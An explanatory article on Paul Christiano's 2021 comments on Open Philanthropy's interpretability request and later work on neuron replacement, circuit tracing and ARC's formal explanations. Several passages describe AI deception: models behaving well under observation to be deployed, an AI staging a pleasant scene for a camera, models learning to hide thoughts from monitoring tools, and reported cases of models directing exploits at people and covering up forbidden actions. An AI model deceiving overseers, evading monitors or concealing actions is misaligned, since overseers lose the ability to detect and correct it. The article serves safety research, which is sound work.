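# Paul Christiano's comments on Open Philanthropy's interpretability request for proposals

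## The 2021 post and the request it answered

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that examines the inside of a trained neural network to work out what algorithm it has learned. In autumn 2021, the funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025) issued a request for proposals (RFP) for grants in this field, hoping the work would make advanced AI safer. Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems working towards what people want, responded within about a week with *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He urged researchers to take very small parts of a network and understand them well enough to write their own versions that could do the same job.

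### Weights, loss and the limits of testing

A neural network is a calculation made up of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and an offset, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, offset b and function f has the activation f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

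Developers set these numbers by training the network, not by hand. They choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. For an image classifier, the loss might be high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, using a great many examples. The trained network works, often very well, but the developers can tell almost nothing about how it works from its list of parameters.

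Developers can test an AI system by feeding it inputs and checking its outputs. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the grant programme, explained in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* why that might fall short. A system may remain capable in a setting it never encountered in training but pursue a goal there that nobody intended. A more sophisticated system that has picked up an undesirable goal and understands how its developers train it may choose to behave well throughout training in order to be deployed. It would then pass every test. Beckstead and Bergal quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that behaving nicely under observation is a sensible strategy for both friendly and unfriendly AIs, so watching them in a sandbox does not tell them apart.

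### Olah's text

The programme offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years, with a deadline in January 2022. Interpretability was one of its four directions, and Chris Olah wrote the text for it. He had led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, counts him among the first to attempt a systematic programme for opening the "black box". Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted the text as *Interpretability* on the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October. Bergal explained in a comment that they had given Olah some feedback and posted the text on his behalf so that he would not be committed to answering readers.

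Olah divided safety failures into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for known problems and train them away, but he saw much less of a plan for problems nobody had thought to test for. Software engineers find unexpected problems in ordinary programs by reading the code. Olah compared a network's parameters to the assembly instructions of a complex program, the low-level commands that a processor executes. If researchers could translate them back into algorithms that people understand, auditors could look for problems as code reviewers do. His example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Researchers found neurons inside it for religion, pregnancy, mental health and other personal attributes, including a neuron for Asian culture that raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Most research on bias had concentrated on a few categories such as race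 and gender, so an auditor with a standard checklist could easily have missed much of this.

Applicants were to map parameters to understandable algorithms. Olah preferred a rigorous understanding of a narrow aspect of a model to a looser understanding of the whole. The methods had to be able to find algorithms that nobody had anticipated. They also had to scale in a weak sense, meaning that with enough human effort they should plausibly lead to complete understanding, and that this effort should not grow exponentially with model size.

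As an aspiration, Olah proposed to "fully reverse engineer" a modern network, and he gave three readings of the phrase:

- **Induction over neurons.** Researchers have a theory of what every neuron does. They check it layer by layer: taking the theories for one layer as given, they show that the weights produce what the theories predict for the next. Olah noted that the same procedure could verify certain safety claims.
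- **A theory of every parameter.** In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a neuron that detects wheels feeds one that detects cars. The weights between them must be positive at the bottom of the image and not elsewhere, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Ideally such a theory would predict parameters before anyone looked at them.
- **Rewriting by hand.** Researchers reproduce the network with weights they write themselves, from their theory alone and without consulting the original.

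By Olah's account, researchers had roughly achieved all three for one part of InceptionV1, its curve circuits, which detect curved lines. That part had about 50,000 parameters and was the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered. Researchers had worked out about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, and nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.

Olah called this focus on small structures the main weakness of the approach, because it might never scale to large models, and he devoted a section to the problem. His favoured remedy was to look for regularities that reduce the work. For instance, early vision neurons come in families that detect the same shape at different angles, so understanding one neuron makes the rest of its family much easier to understand. Olah estimated that such regularities could reduce the work by up to a factor of 50. Open Philanthropy said it was particularly interested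 in proposals on scaling.

### Why Christiano wanted to look inside

Christiano agreed with nearly all of this, but he said his thoughts were off-the-cuff and that he was no expert, with almost no first-hand experience of interpretability work. He knew the wider problem of AI alignment well, though. In December 2021, Daniel Filan introduced him on the podcast AXRP as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which had issued the request.

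Christiano's case begins with the fear that a powerful AI might deliberately do something destructive that no one wanted. If researchers had a reasonably complete account of how the model was thinking, they would see in advance that it behaved well in training only because people were watching, and that it was able and inclined to do harm once deployed. Even a partial account could help settle disputes about how models will behave in new situations. He claimed only that this would give people a clearer warning, which might or might not leave them enough time to fix the problem.

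He then observed that many proposals for training safe AI include interpretability. Developers might use it to find cases where a model would behave badly, to make sure that it never develops deceptive intent, or to learn what information it has about the world so that they can judge its answers. He illustrated the last use to Filan with an AI that must produce a future that looks good on camera. It builds a pleasant village in front of the lens while the world beyond is in ruins, and the footage reassures everyone. To keep the camera pointed the right way, however, the AI must represent what lies outside the frame, so a tool that read its internal state could reveal the difference between that and what it shows. Christiano saw few other credible approaches to this kind of problem.

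Developers in 2026 have a version of the same worry about systems already in use. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports concern at Anthropic that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

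Christiano also raised a difficulty with his own proposal. If developers train a model so that their tools never detect a certain kind of thought, the model will learn to hide the thought through gradient descent, because hiding it satisfies the training signal as well as removing it. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), had already quoted a warning from Olah and his co-authors that a model optimised to look right in their interface might end up fooling them. Christiano did not know whether any technique would ever withstand such pressure. He valued the work anyway because the tools would still provide early warning, and because many uses in training would put less pressure on them. A model might also learn to hide its thinking without such training, but he thought this could be extremely hard and that careful observers would probably see it happening.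 Even if the most advanced systems managed it, researchers would still have learned a great deal from weaker ones.

The strength of this reply depends on how developers respond to a warning. They lose nothing by stopping when they find deceptive intent in a model's internals, but retraining until the warning disappears selects for models that don't trigger it, which is the same pressure applied more slowly. Preventing deceptive intent, one of the uses on Christiano's list, encourages this kind of retraining.

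### The argument about scale

Christiano thought the field hardly had a method yet, whereas Olah was concerned that its method might not scale to large models. Christiano wrote that researchers almost never understood any part of a network well, so the bottleneck could not be that good methods scaled poorly. He leaned "slightly further" than Olah towards detailed work on tiny parts of networks. He conceded that this was partly an aesthetic judgement, but also gave concrete reasons.

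One was automation. Even if nobody ever found a cleverer method, developers could automate the literal steps a person goes through to understand a piece of a network, and Christiano thought there was a very good chance that this would in the long run be cheap enough for the largest models. Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion parameters, is 640,000 times the size of the curve circuits. People could not repeat that analysis so many times, but machines perhaps could, provided that the work per piece stays roughly constant as models grow and that the pieces make sense more or less separately. Christiano expected, however, that a neuron would often make sense only in the context of many others.

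By late 2026 part of the prediction had come true. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes work at the interpretability company Goodfire in which AI agents run experiments on neurons in bulk. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons using machine-written descriptions and other automated readings, sometimes letting a Claude agent choose. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers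 trained on labelled examples. A pseudonymous reader of Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds it well thought through but points out that outsiders cannot tell whether it carries over to the unpublished designs of the leading laboratories. A larger gap is that Christiano was asking for a substitute that can do what the neuron does, which is much more than a description of when it fires, and the cost of automating that step is still unknown.

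Christiano also expected every worked example to teach researchers something about method and about the general structure of networks, until they knew enough to write an algorithm that scales. The families of rotated detectors support this view, but another example complicates it. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as evidence that networks combine unrelated concepts to save space, and much of the field came to believe it. Cammarata now says they misread the circuit, because no later neuron reads the combined signal back out. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit with the right shape. If Cammarata is right, one example taught researchers a false general lesson. That supports Christiano's insistence on depth, since tracing what the later neurons did with the signal would have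 exposed the mistake, but it counts somewhat against the hope that insight builds up with the number of examples.

His last reason was an intuition that computing power was very unlikely to be what held the field back. If it were, interpretability would in some sense be one of the easiest parts of machine learning to work on, and he would expect extremely rapid progress. The inference is loose, because a field can also move slowly when few people work in it or get credit for it, and Christiano himself worried that careful circuit work would go unappreciated. Later experience supports his intuition better. By 2024 researchers could run sparse autoencoders on real language models, but what these captured was still far from complete. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius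 Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best of these into a single layer of a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The figure is an extrapolation, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that the conversion into computation is hard to do well.

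Christiano said he would have changed his mind and told researchers to concentrate on scale if they had worked through many small circuits and the task was getting no easier and teaching them nothing general. In 2021 they had very few deep examples of anything beyond low-level vision. Two prominent teams have since turned away from full reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) announced the change for Google DeepMind, and Lindsey did so for Anthropic a year later. But Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, such as misbehaving models that need investigating now, rather than the condition Christiano set. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding networks directly may be far better than the field had believed.

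### Small models and the "Valley of Confused Abstractions"

Christiano had become much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability over the previous four years, and he gave Olah "a lot of epistemic credit" for championing it during that time. Commenting on Hubinger's account in 2019, Olah had wanted such credit to go to a wider community around *Distill*, the online journal he founded. But Christiano doubted Olah about a graph he liked to show of how easy models are to interpret as they grow stronger. In the graph, very simple models are easy to interpret, since anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Interpretability then dips in the "Valley of Confused Abstractions", where models are too weak to express the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. As models grow stronger still, their concepts become crisp, up to about human level, and then increasingly alien.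 Anyone who trusts the graph has a reason to skip small networks and study stronger ones.

Christiano expected small models to be more tractable and feared that researchers would move to large ones too early. He argued that as models grow, their most interpretable parts get easier to understand while their least interpretable parts get harder, and that researchers should in some sense be aiming at the hard parts. He partly deferred to Olah's experience, and admitted there was a good chance that a project on a tiny network for recognising handwritten digits would turn into an exercise in what it means to "understand" a linear regression.

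In a comment on the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah later asked people not to take the graph too seriously, describing it as a vague intuition he had drawn for a talk in about 2017. He did stand by a rough pattern in image models. A digit classifier with no hidden layer (no neurons between input and output) is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard, but larger image networks such as AlexNet and then InceptionV1 become easier again. The cause might be weak models, but it might also be overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples, or some peculiarity of vision. Nanda doubted that the valley exists in language models, because the smallest transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, had been easier to interpret than large ones.

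Cammarata has since varied size alone. A few ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, with no change in its size or training data, made nearly all the neurons in its once baffling last layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but the concepts were not confused. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and a 300-fold range is modest compared with the difference in size between a digit classifier and a language model. Within that range, the result supports Christiano's suspicion that small networks need not be muddled.

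Christiano was somewhat more excited about large language models than about vision, because he thought they were more likely to resemble the systems that would matter in the long run. But he advised newcomers to stay close to the existing work on images, where he expected the core difficulties to be much the same. He suggested that a strong first project would be to go back to the curve detectors and "finish the job".

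## Replacing part of a network, from curve detectors to language models

Christiano wanted someone to finish the work on ten neurons in InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how these neurons detect curves, then set weights by hand to make artificial neurons that do the same. Christiano was most excited by a preliminary experiment in which they replaced the original neurons in the network with the artificial ones.

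### Ten neurons and a handmade copy

InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in an image. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2020), an earlier article by largely the same group, described how the ten neurons behave. Each neuron fires most strongly for curves facing one direction, and less as the curve turns away from that direction. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference. Together the ten neurons cover most directions, with a few gaps.

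The detectors take shape over several layers. Early neurons called Gabor filters respond to edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these into rough lines, then into clean lines and early curves, and finally into curves. At each step, a neuron has positive weights for simpler pieces that lie along the outline of its shape, each tilted to match the outline at that point. A detector for an arch, for instance, adds up the evidence for a rising line on the left, a level line at the top and a falling line on the right. Detectors for curves facing other directions use the same pattern, rotated.

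The rule is regular enough to fit into a short program. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. He called it a "clean room" reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program without looking at the original code. The program's neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles much as the originals did, but they lacked the originals' tolerance of colour and texture.

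According to Christiano, setting the ten neurons' activations to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the handmade version recovered half of the loss. He thought replacing pieces of a network without degrading its performance was "the right game to be playing". If it worked, he thought, the evidence would be much stronger than for anything else people thought they knew about neural networks.

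The earlier article shows why he rated it so highly. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained the kind of curve that one of the neurons seemed to prefer. Images that made the neuron fire strongly nearly always contained one. But strong firing is rare, so the group also weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. On that measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's output. The group attributed the rest to noise and labelling mistakes, and a closer look revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That explanation may well be right, but looking at more images cannot establish whether later layers use the other 45%. Replacing the neuron can establish this, because if a substitute that responds only to curves serves the network equally well, the remainder was noise.

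### What recovering half is worth

Christiano had several reservations about the result. The sample was small enough that the effect could be noise, though he doubted that all of it was. He also suspected that curve detectors are among the easiest circuits in the network to replace, and that a random neuron would be much harder. Above all, he thought the group could predictably have got cleaner results with more time. They had put little effort into the experiment and had listed obvious improvements, such as giving the grey-scale copy some colour.

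The most general of his objections concerns the baseline, the damaged network from which researchers measure recovery. If A stands for accuracy, the recovered share is

R = (A_substitute − A_baseline) / (A_original − A_baseline).

Suppose the original network labels 90% of images correctly, zeroing the neurons lowers this to 86.7%, and the handmade copy brings it back up to 88.35%. Then R = 1.65 / 3.3, or 50%. Now suppose that fixing each neuron at its average activation, which is the same for every image and so carries no information about curves, also gives 88.35%. Measured from this new baseline, the copy has recovered nothing. Zeroing did much of its damage by feeding later layers unusual values, and almost any values closer to normal would have helped. Retraining could set an even higher baseline. If a network trained from scratch without the ten neurons reached 89.5%, it would be more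 accurate than the network with the copy.

The problem is probably milder for curve neurons than for most, because they are inactive at about 90% of positions in an image, which makes zero their usual value. A more informative comparison would be a detector for any edge at the right angle, because the natural neurons also respond weakly to straight edges. If that detector recovered as much as the handmade copy, the experiment would show only that the network needs to detect edges there, not necessarily curves.

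Christiano proposed aiming for a copy that works at least as well as the original. When A_substitute equals A_original, R is 100% whatever the baseline, so there is no need to argue about which baseline to use. He thought this was feasible and suggested three changes to the method.

The first was to drop the requirement that the copy have the same architecture as the original. A researcher could replace a neuron with any efficient function of the neurons before it, which makes full recovery much more plausible. The researcher would still have to understand the function, since a second neural network trained to predict the neuron's activations might restore the accuracy perfectly without explaining anything. When a reader of the post suggested predicting one set of neurons from another, someone replied by asking what anyone would learn from finding that half a layer explains 40% of the variation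 in the other half.

Christiano also wanted researchers to study where their copy diverges from the original, correct the copy and repeat. Olah had avoided looking at the original while writing his version, which is a simple protection against cheating. Christiano admitted that his approach requires a subtler judgement about whether the researcher still understands the result, since someone can patch a program until it works without knowing why.

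Finally, he would have accepted a replacement for less than the whole family, such as the detector for a single direction. Other parts of a network will not always come in rotated sets, so researchers should get used to replacing smaller pieces. The effect of a smaller piece is harder to measure. If the ten neurons together account for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, one of them may account for about a third of a point. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of a score measured on n images is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 0.95 points for 1,000 images and 0.13 points for 50,000. Comparing both networks on the same images reduces the noise, but testing a single neuron still takes a great many images.

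Later work suggests that the ten neurons are not InceptionV1's only curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found more curve detectors that individual neurons had not revealed. These filled gaps in the directions covered by the known detectors. The 2020 article had reported the gaps and attributed them partly to neurons that respond to curves in two directions. If the network also detects curves outside the ten neurons, zeroing those neurons understates how much it relies on curves, and even a perfect copy of them would explain only part of its curve detection.

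### Neurons without simple stories

Christiano did not expect most neurons to be as tidy as these. He thought many would be complicated messes of unfamiliar concepts, and that a person could grasp only one small aspect of them at a time. Open Philanthropy's request treated polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as something to avoid. Christiano was sceptical that powerful systems could avoid them. He compared a neuron to a transistor in his computer, which takes part in whatever the machine is doing, so it makes little sense to ask what its topic is. But he had also expected the networks of 2021 to be quite polysemantic, and he took the success with curves as a sign that he might be wrong and that things could stay simple for longer.

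For messy neurons, his fallback goal was to write algorithms that people fully understand and that achieve the same loss, even if no single neuron has a simple explanation. He thought its feasibility might depend on factored cognition, the idea that people can build arbitrarily complex structures, in ways they understand, out of parts they understand. Iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme Christiano had already proposed, also relies on this idea. In that scheme, a person answers hard questions by handing pieces of them to AI assistants, developers train a new model to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats. Both projects could fail if some problems do not divide into pieces that people can follow.

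Christiano thought even that outcome would be useful, because research on factored cognition lacked good examples of machines that understand something important in ways people can't, and a network that resisted explanation would be one. A commenter suggested, as a possible example, a network that identifies which neurotransmitter a neuron specialises in from electron microscope images of neural tissue, a task human experts did not know how to do.

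Recent evidence mostly favours the tidier view on the narrower question of whether neurons are messy. The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that the two share. Roughly 90% of cases in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent oddities seem to arise as neurons gradually extend what they respond to. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

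Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in an open Llama model fires on prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and about the evangelist John. These prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though the same neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which tend to represent related concepts. This supports Christiano's caveat that a neuron will often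 make sense only when considered together with others, and it makes replacing one neuron at a time a poor way to test an explanation of how a model recalls a fact.

Goodfire has come close to running Christiano's test on a modern language model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short English description of what a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B does. Another model then used the description to simulate the neuron's activation word by word where it fires strongly. The simulated values undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. This is a better score than the curve copy's, on a much less convenient kind of neuron. It still falls short of Christiano's goal, because a language model reading a description is not an algorithm that anyone fully understands, and that model may be doing the most important part of the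 work.

Scale is a further problem. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers (blocks of neurons that it uses selectively), which raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply on the forum LessWrong (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same rise in loss in tests of 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of one), but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Some other families had much smaller increases, such as 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons has a clear description, someone has to combine the descriptions to understand what the model is doing, which is the step that factored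 cognition is about.

### Testing explanations of language models

In December 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, proposed a more systematic test called causal scrubbing. Researchers first state which parts of a network matter for a task and what information each part carries. They then replace each part's activations with ones recorded on a different input, chosen so that the part should carry the same information if their hypothesis is right. If a neuron signals only the direction of a curve, replacing its activation on a dinner plate with its activation on a clock face whose rim curves the same way should not hurt performance. A drop in performance shows that the network was using something the researchers had left out.

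The borrowed activations are values the neuron really produces, which avoids much of the trouble with zeros. But causal scrubbing requires less than Christiano asked for, because nobody has to write down how one part computes its output from another's. A hypothesis under which every detail matters also passes automatically. Errors can cancel out too, so a good score does not prove that an explanation is right.

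By 2023 researchers at Redwood and elsewhere were arguing over how much of a language model's loss their explanations recovered, and how much such a percentage meant. The percentage again depends on the baseline. A model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Suppose a good model has a loss of 2.0 and a substitute built from an explanation of it reaches 2.8. The substitute has recovered 8.0 of the 8.8 points between them, or 91%. But a far smaller and weaker model might also reach 2.8, since the first few points come from knowing which words are common and which tend to follow one another. The explanation could then cover everything the weak model can do without covering anything that makes the good model better. Bushnaq tried to put the shortfall on a less misleading scale by converting lost performance into training computation.

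Researchers at Anthropic later built substitutes for much larger parts of a model. In *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025), they first find features, the interpretable building blocks of the model's computation, and then describe the circuits through which these features interact. They train a component called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the model's neuron layers from a limited number of active features. They then replace those layers with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. It keeps the original model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words.

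By itself, the replacement model picked the same most likely next token as the original in only about half of cases. The best version in Goodfire's replication, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, reached 59% token accuracy with about 79 features active at a time, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results. To study how a model handles a particular prompt, Anthropic's researchers therefore add error terms. If a layer's true output is y and the transcoder gives ŷ, the error term is e = y − ŷ, and adding it back restores the true output exactly. Their diagrams show error terms alongside features, so a reader can see where an answer depends on something unexplained.

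With the error terms in place, the substitute matches the original by construction, so the match proves nothing. Christiano's test applies only to the version without them, and its outputs differ from the original's far too often to pass. That version is also a different kind of substitute from the one he had in mind, because training produced the transcoder and people name its features afterwards. A perfect score would show that a sparse set of features is enough to reproduce the model's behavior, but not that anyone understood those features. According to inneratom-ai, the research group Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model, so neurons may offer another route.

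### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Results like these have divided the field over whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a Google DeepMind team's turn away from full reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that bear directly on whether the arrival of human-level AI goes well and where its skills give it an advantage, and it judges progress by empirical feedback.

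The Anthropic work Lindsey describes should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of it investigates past incidents. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already feed into monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

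The pragmatic case is easy to make for problems that developers know about. An investigator who asks why a model hid a file needs only that answer, and can check it by intervening on the model, even if the other 40% of its behaviour is unexplained. Christiano thought that even partial understanding could settle disputes and provide a warning. The case is weaker for the failures Olah had in mind, which nobody thought to look for. Developers can measure how often a monitor catches known kinds of misbehaviour, but they learn little from this about what else it misses. A replacement test at least measures how much is unexplained, and that remainder could include a plan nobody anticipated. Christiano's fear that researchers would drift towards the most interpretable parts of large models also applies here, since practical work naturally starts with what the tools can already interpret.

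How much hope remains for the ambitious programme depends partly on why it stalled. Cammarata thinks researchers wrongly concluded that neurons were hopelessly tangled, and so studied trained approximations such as sparse autoencoders when they could have studied the network itself. *Media Monitor* cites two people who are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because researchers can know a neuron's main job without knowing what the network does with it.

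Google DeepMind's team changed course ten months before Cammarata's essay appeared, so the essay did not influence that decision. Anthropic made its announcement ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their findings on neurons there. Lindsey's team still lists basic science of model cognition among its research directions.

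## ARC's formal definition of an explanation

Christiano's 2021 test relies on a person to judge whether they understand the substitute they have written. From 2022 he and his colleagues at ARC looked for a definition of "explanation" that a computer could apply without that judgement. They have published a way of scoring explanations and a list of properties the definition should have, but have not yet found a definition with those properties.

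### Two reasons for the same picture

ARC was motivated by the problem in Christiano's example of the staged village, which is how to get a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would expect to hear. ARC calls this eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose a model predicts that a camera will record a smiling human face. It may be predicting that a person will stand in front of the lens and calculating how light will reflect off them, or it may be predicting tampering, in which somebody feeds the camera a photograph of a face. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from December 2022, Christiano wanted explanations specific enough to distinguish the two cases.

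ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* favours an explanation that starts from the model's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, and shows how they produce the behaviour. It sets aside the easy answer that the model predicts a face because training rewarded predictions that matched reality, since that is equally true in both cases and so doesn't help.

Christiano gave a deliberately crude example of success. Researchers find a neuron that is active when a person is in front of the camera, and experiments confirm that its activity leads to faces in the predicted image. In a case of tampering, the face would appear without the neuron being active. He did not expect to find anything so convenient. If the model represents the person through a complicated function of many neurons, researchers have to find that function, so ARC's plan needs much of the same progress as mechanistic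 interpretability.

### The trouble with proofs

A proof is a formal explanation that a computer can check. ARC supported a project in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others constructed several proofs of lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained to do an algorithmic task. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws lessons from comparing these proofs. A brute-force proof checks every possible input, so it gives the exact accuracy but is very long. A trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0% is short but useless. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better guarantees for their length, so understanding the model had a measurable benefit.

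ARC nevertheless concluded that proofs would be unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose 1,000 incidental terms feed into a neuron, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Without more information about the terms, a proof must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives an error of up to 10. If they are unrelated and as often positive as negative, their sum will typically be no more than about 0.3. Over many layers, the worst-case bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

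Proving that the terms are unrelated is often harder still. ARC's example is a pair of curve detectors in an image network, an early one that feeds a later one. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, someone would have to prove that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the signal. Researchers who study circuits assume that there isn't one until somebody points it out, and ARC wanted to formalize this way of reasoning.

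The project's evidence is modest because it concerns one very small model, and ARC's conclusion about large networks rests mostly on the general argument. ARC also drafted an explanation of the same model that estimated the error terms instead of proving bounds on them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, partly because a proof has to give a guaranteed minimum, which cannot exceed the true accuracy, whereas an estimate is a best guess with no guarantee.

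### Best guesses that arguments can change

The central assumption is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, took from existing mathematical practice. Let E[X] stand for the average value of a quantity X. If nobody has given a reason to think that X and Y are related, estimate

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y],

and revise the estimate if someone finds a correlation.

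Mathematicians assume independence to estimate how many twin primes there are, meaning pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such prime pairs, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore call such conclusions defeasible, meaning that a new argument can overturn them, even when their estimated probability is 1.

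A heuristic estimator is a program that would do this kind of reasoning automatically. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π, and returns its best guess for the value of Y, which ARC now writes as G(Y | π). The estimator does not search for arguments, just as a proof checker does not write proofs. ARC's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each of the 20 digits could be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that computes the first digit, 5, changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument that computes the next digit, 4, brings it back to 90. After 20 such arguments, the answer is exact.

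Assuming independence can give a poor estimate even in a tiny network. Christiano and colleagues consider a circuit with three inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Two intermediate gates feed the output, which is 1 when exactly one of the gates is 1. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the estimated chance that the output is 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But the gates share an input and are highly correlated, and the true chance is 25%. An argument that includes the correlation ought to correct the estimate.

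Nobody had written a general estimator that handles such arguments properly. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should respect proofs, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, which tracks whichever correlations are specified, often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1. In later work, ARC tried to add the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. It rejected one way of formalising this requirement and left the question open.

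Even with a good estimator, valid arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Anyone who chooses which arguments to supply can exploit this, so a safety estimate also depends on how somebody searched for the arguments behind it.

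### Counting surprise in bits

An estimator needs some way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC's proposal is surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities in bits, the unit of information:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

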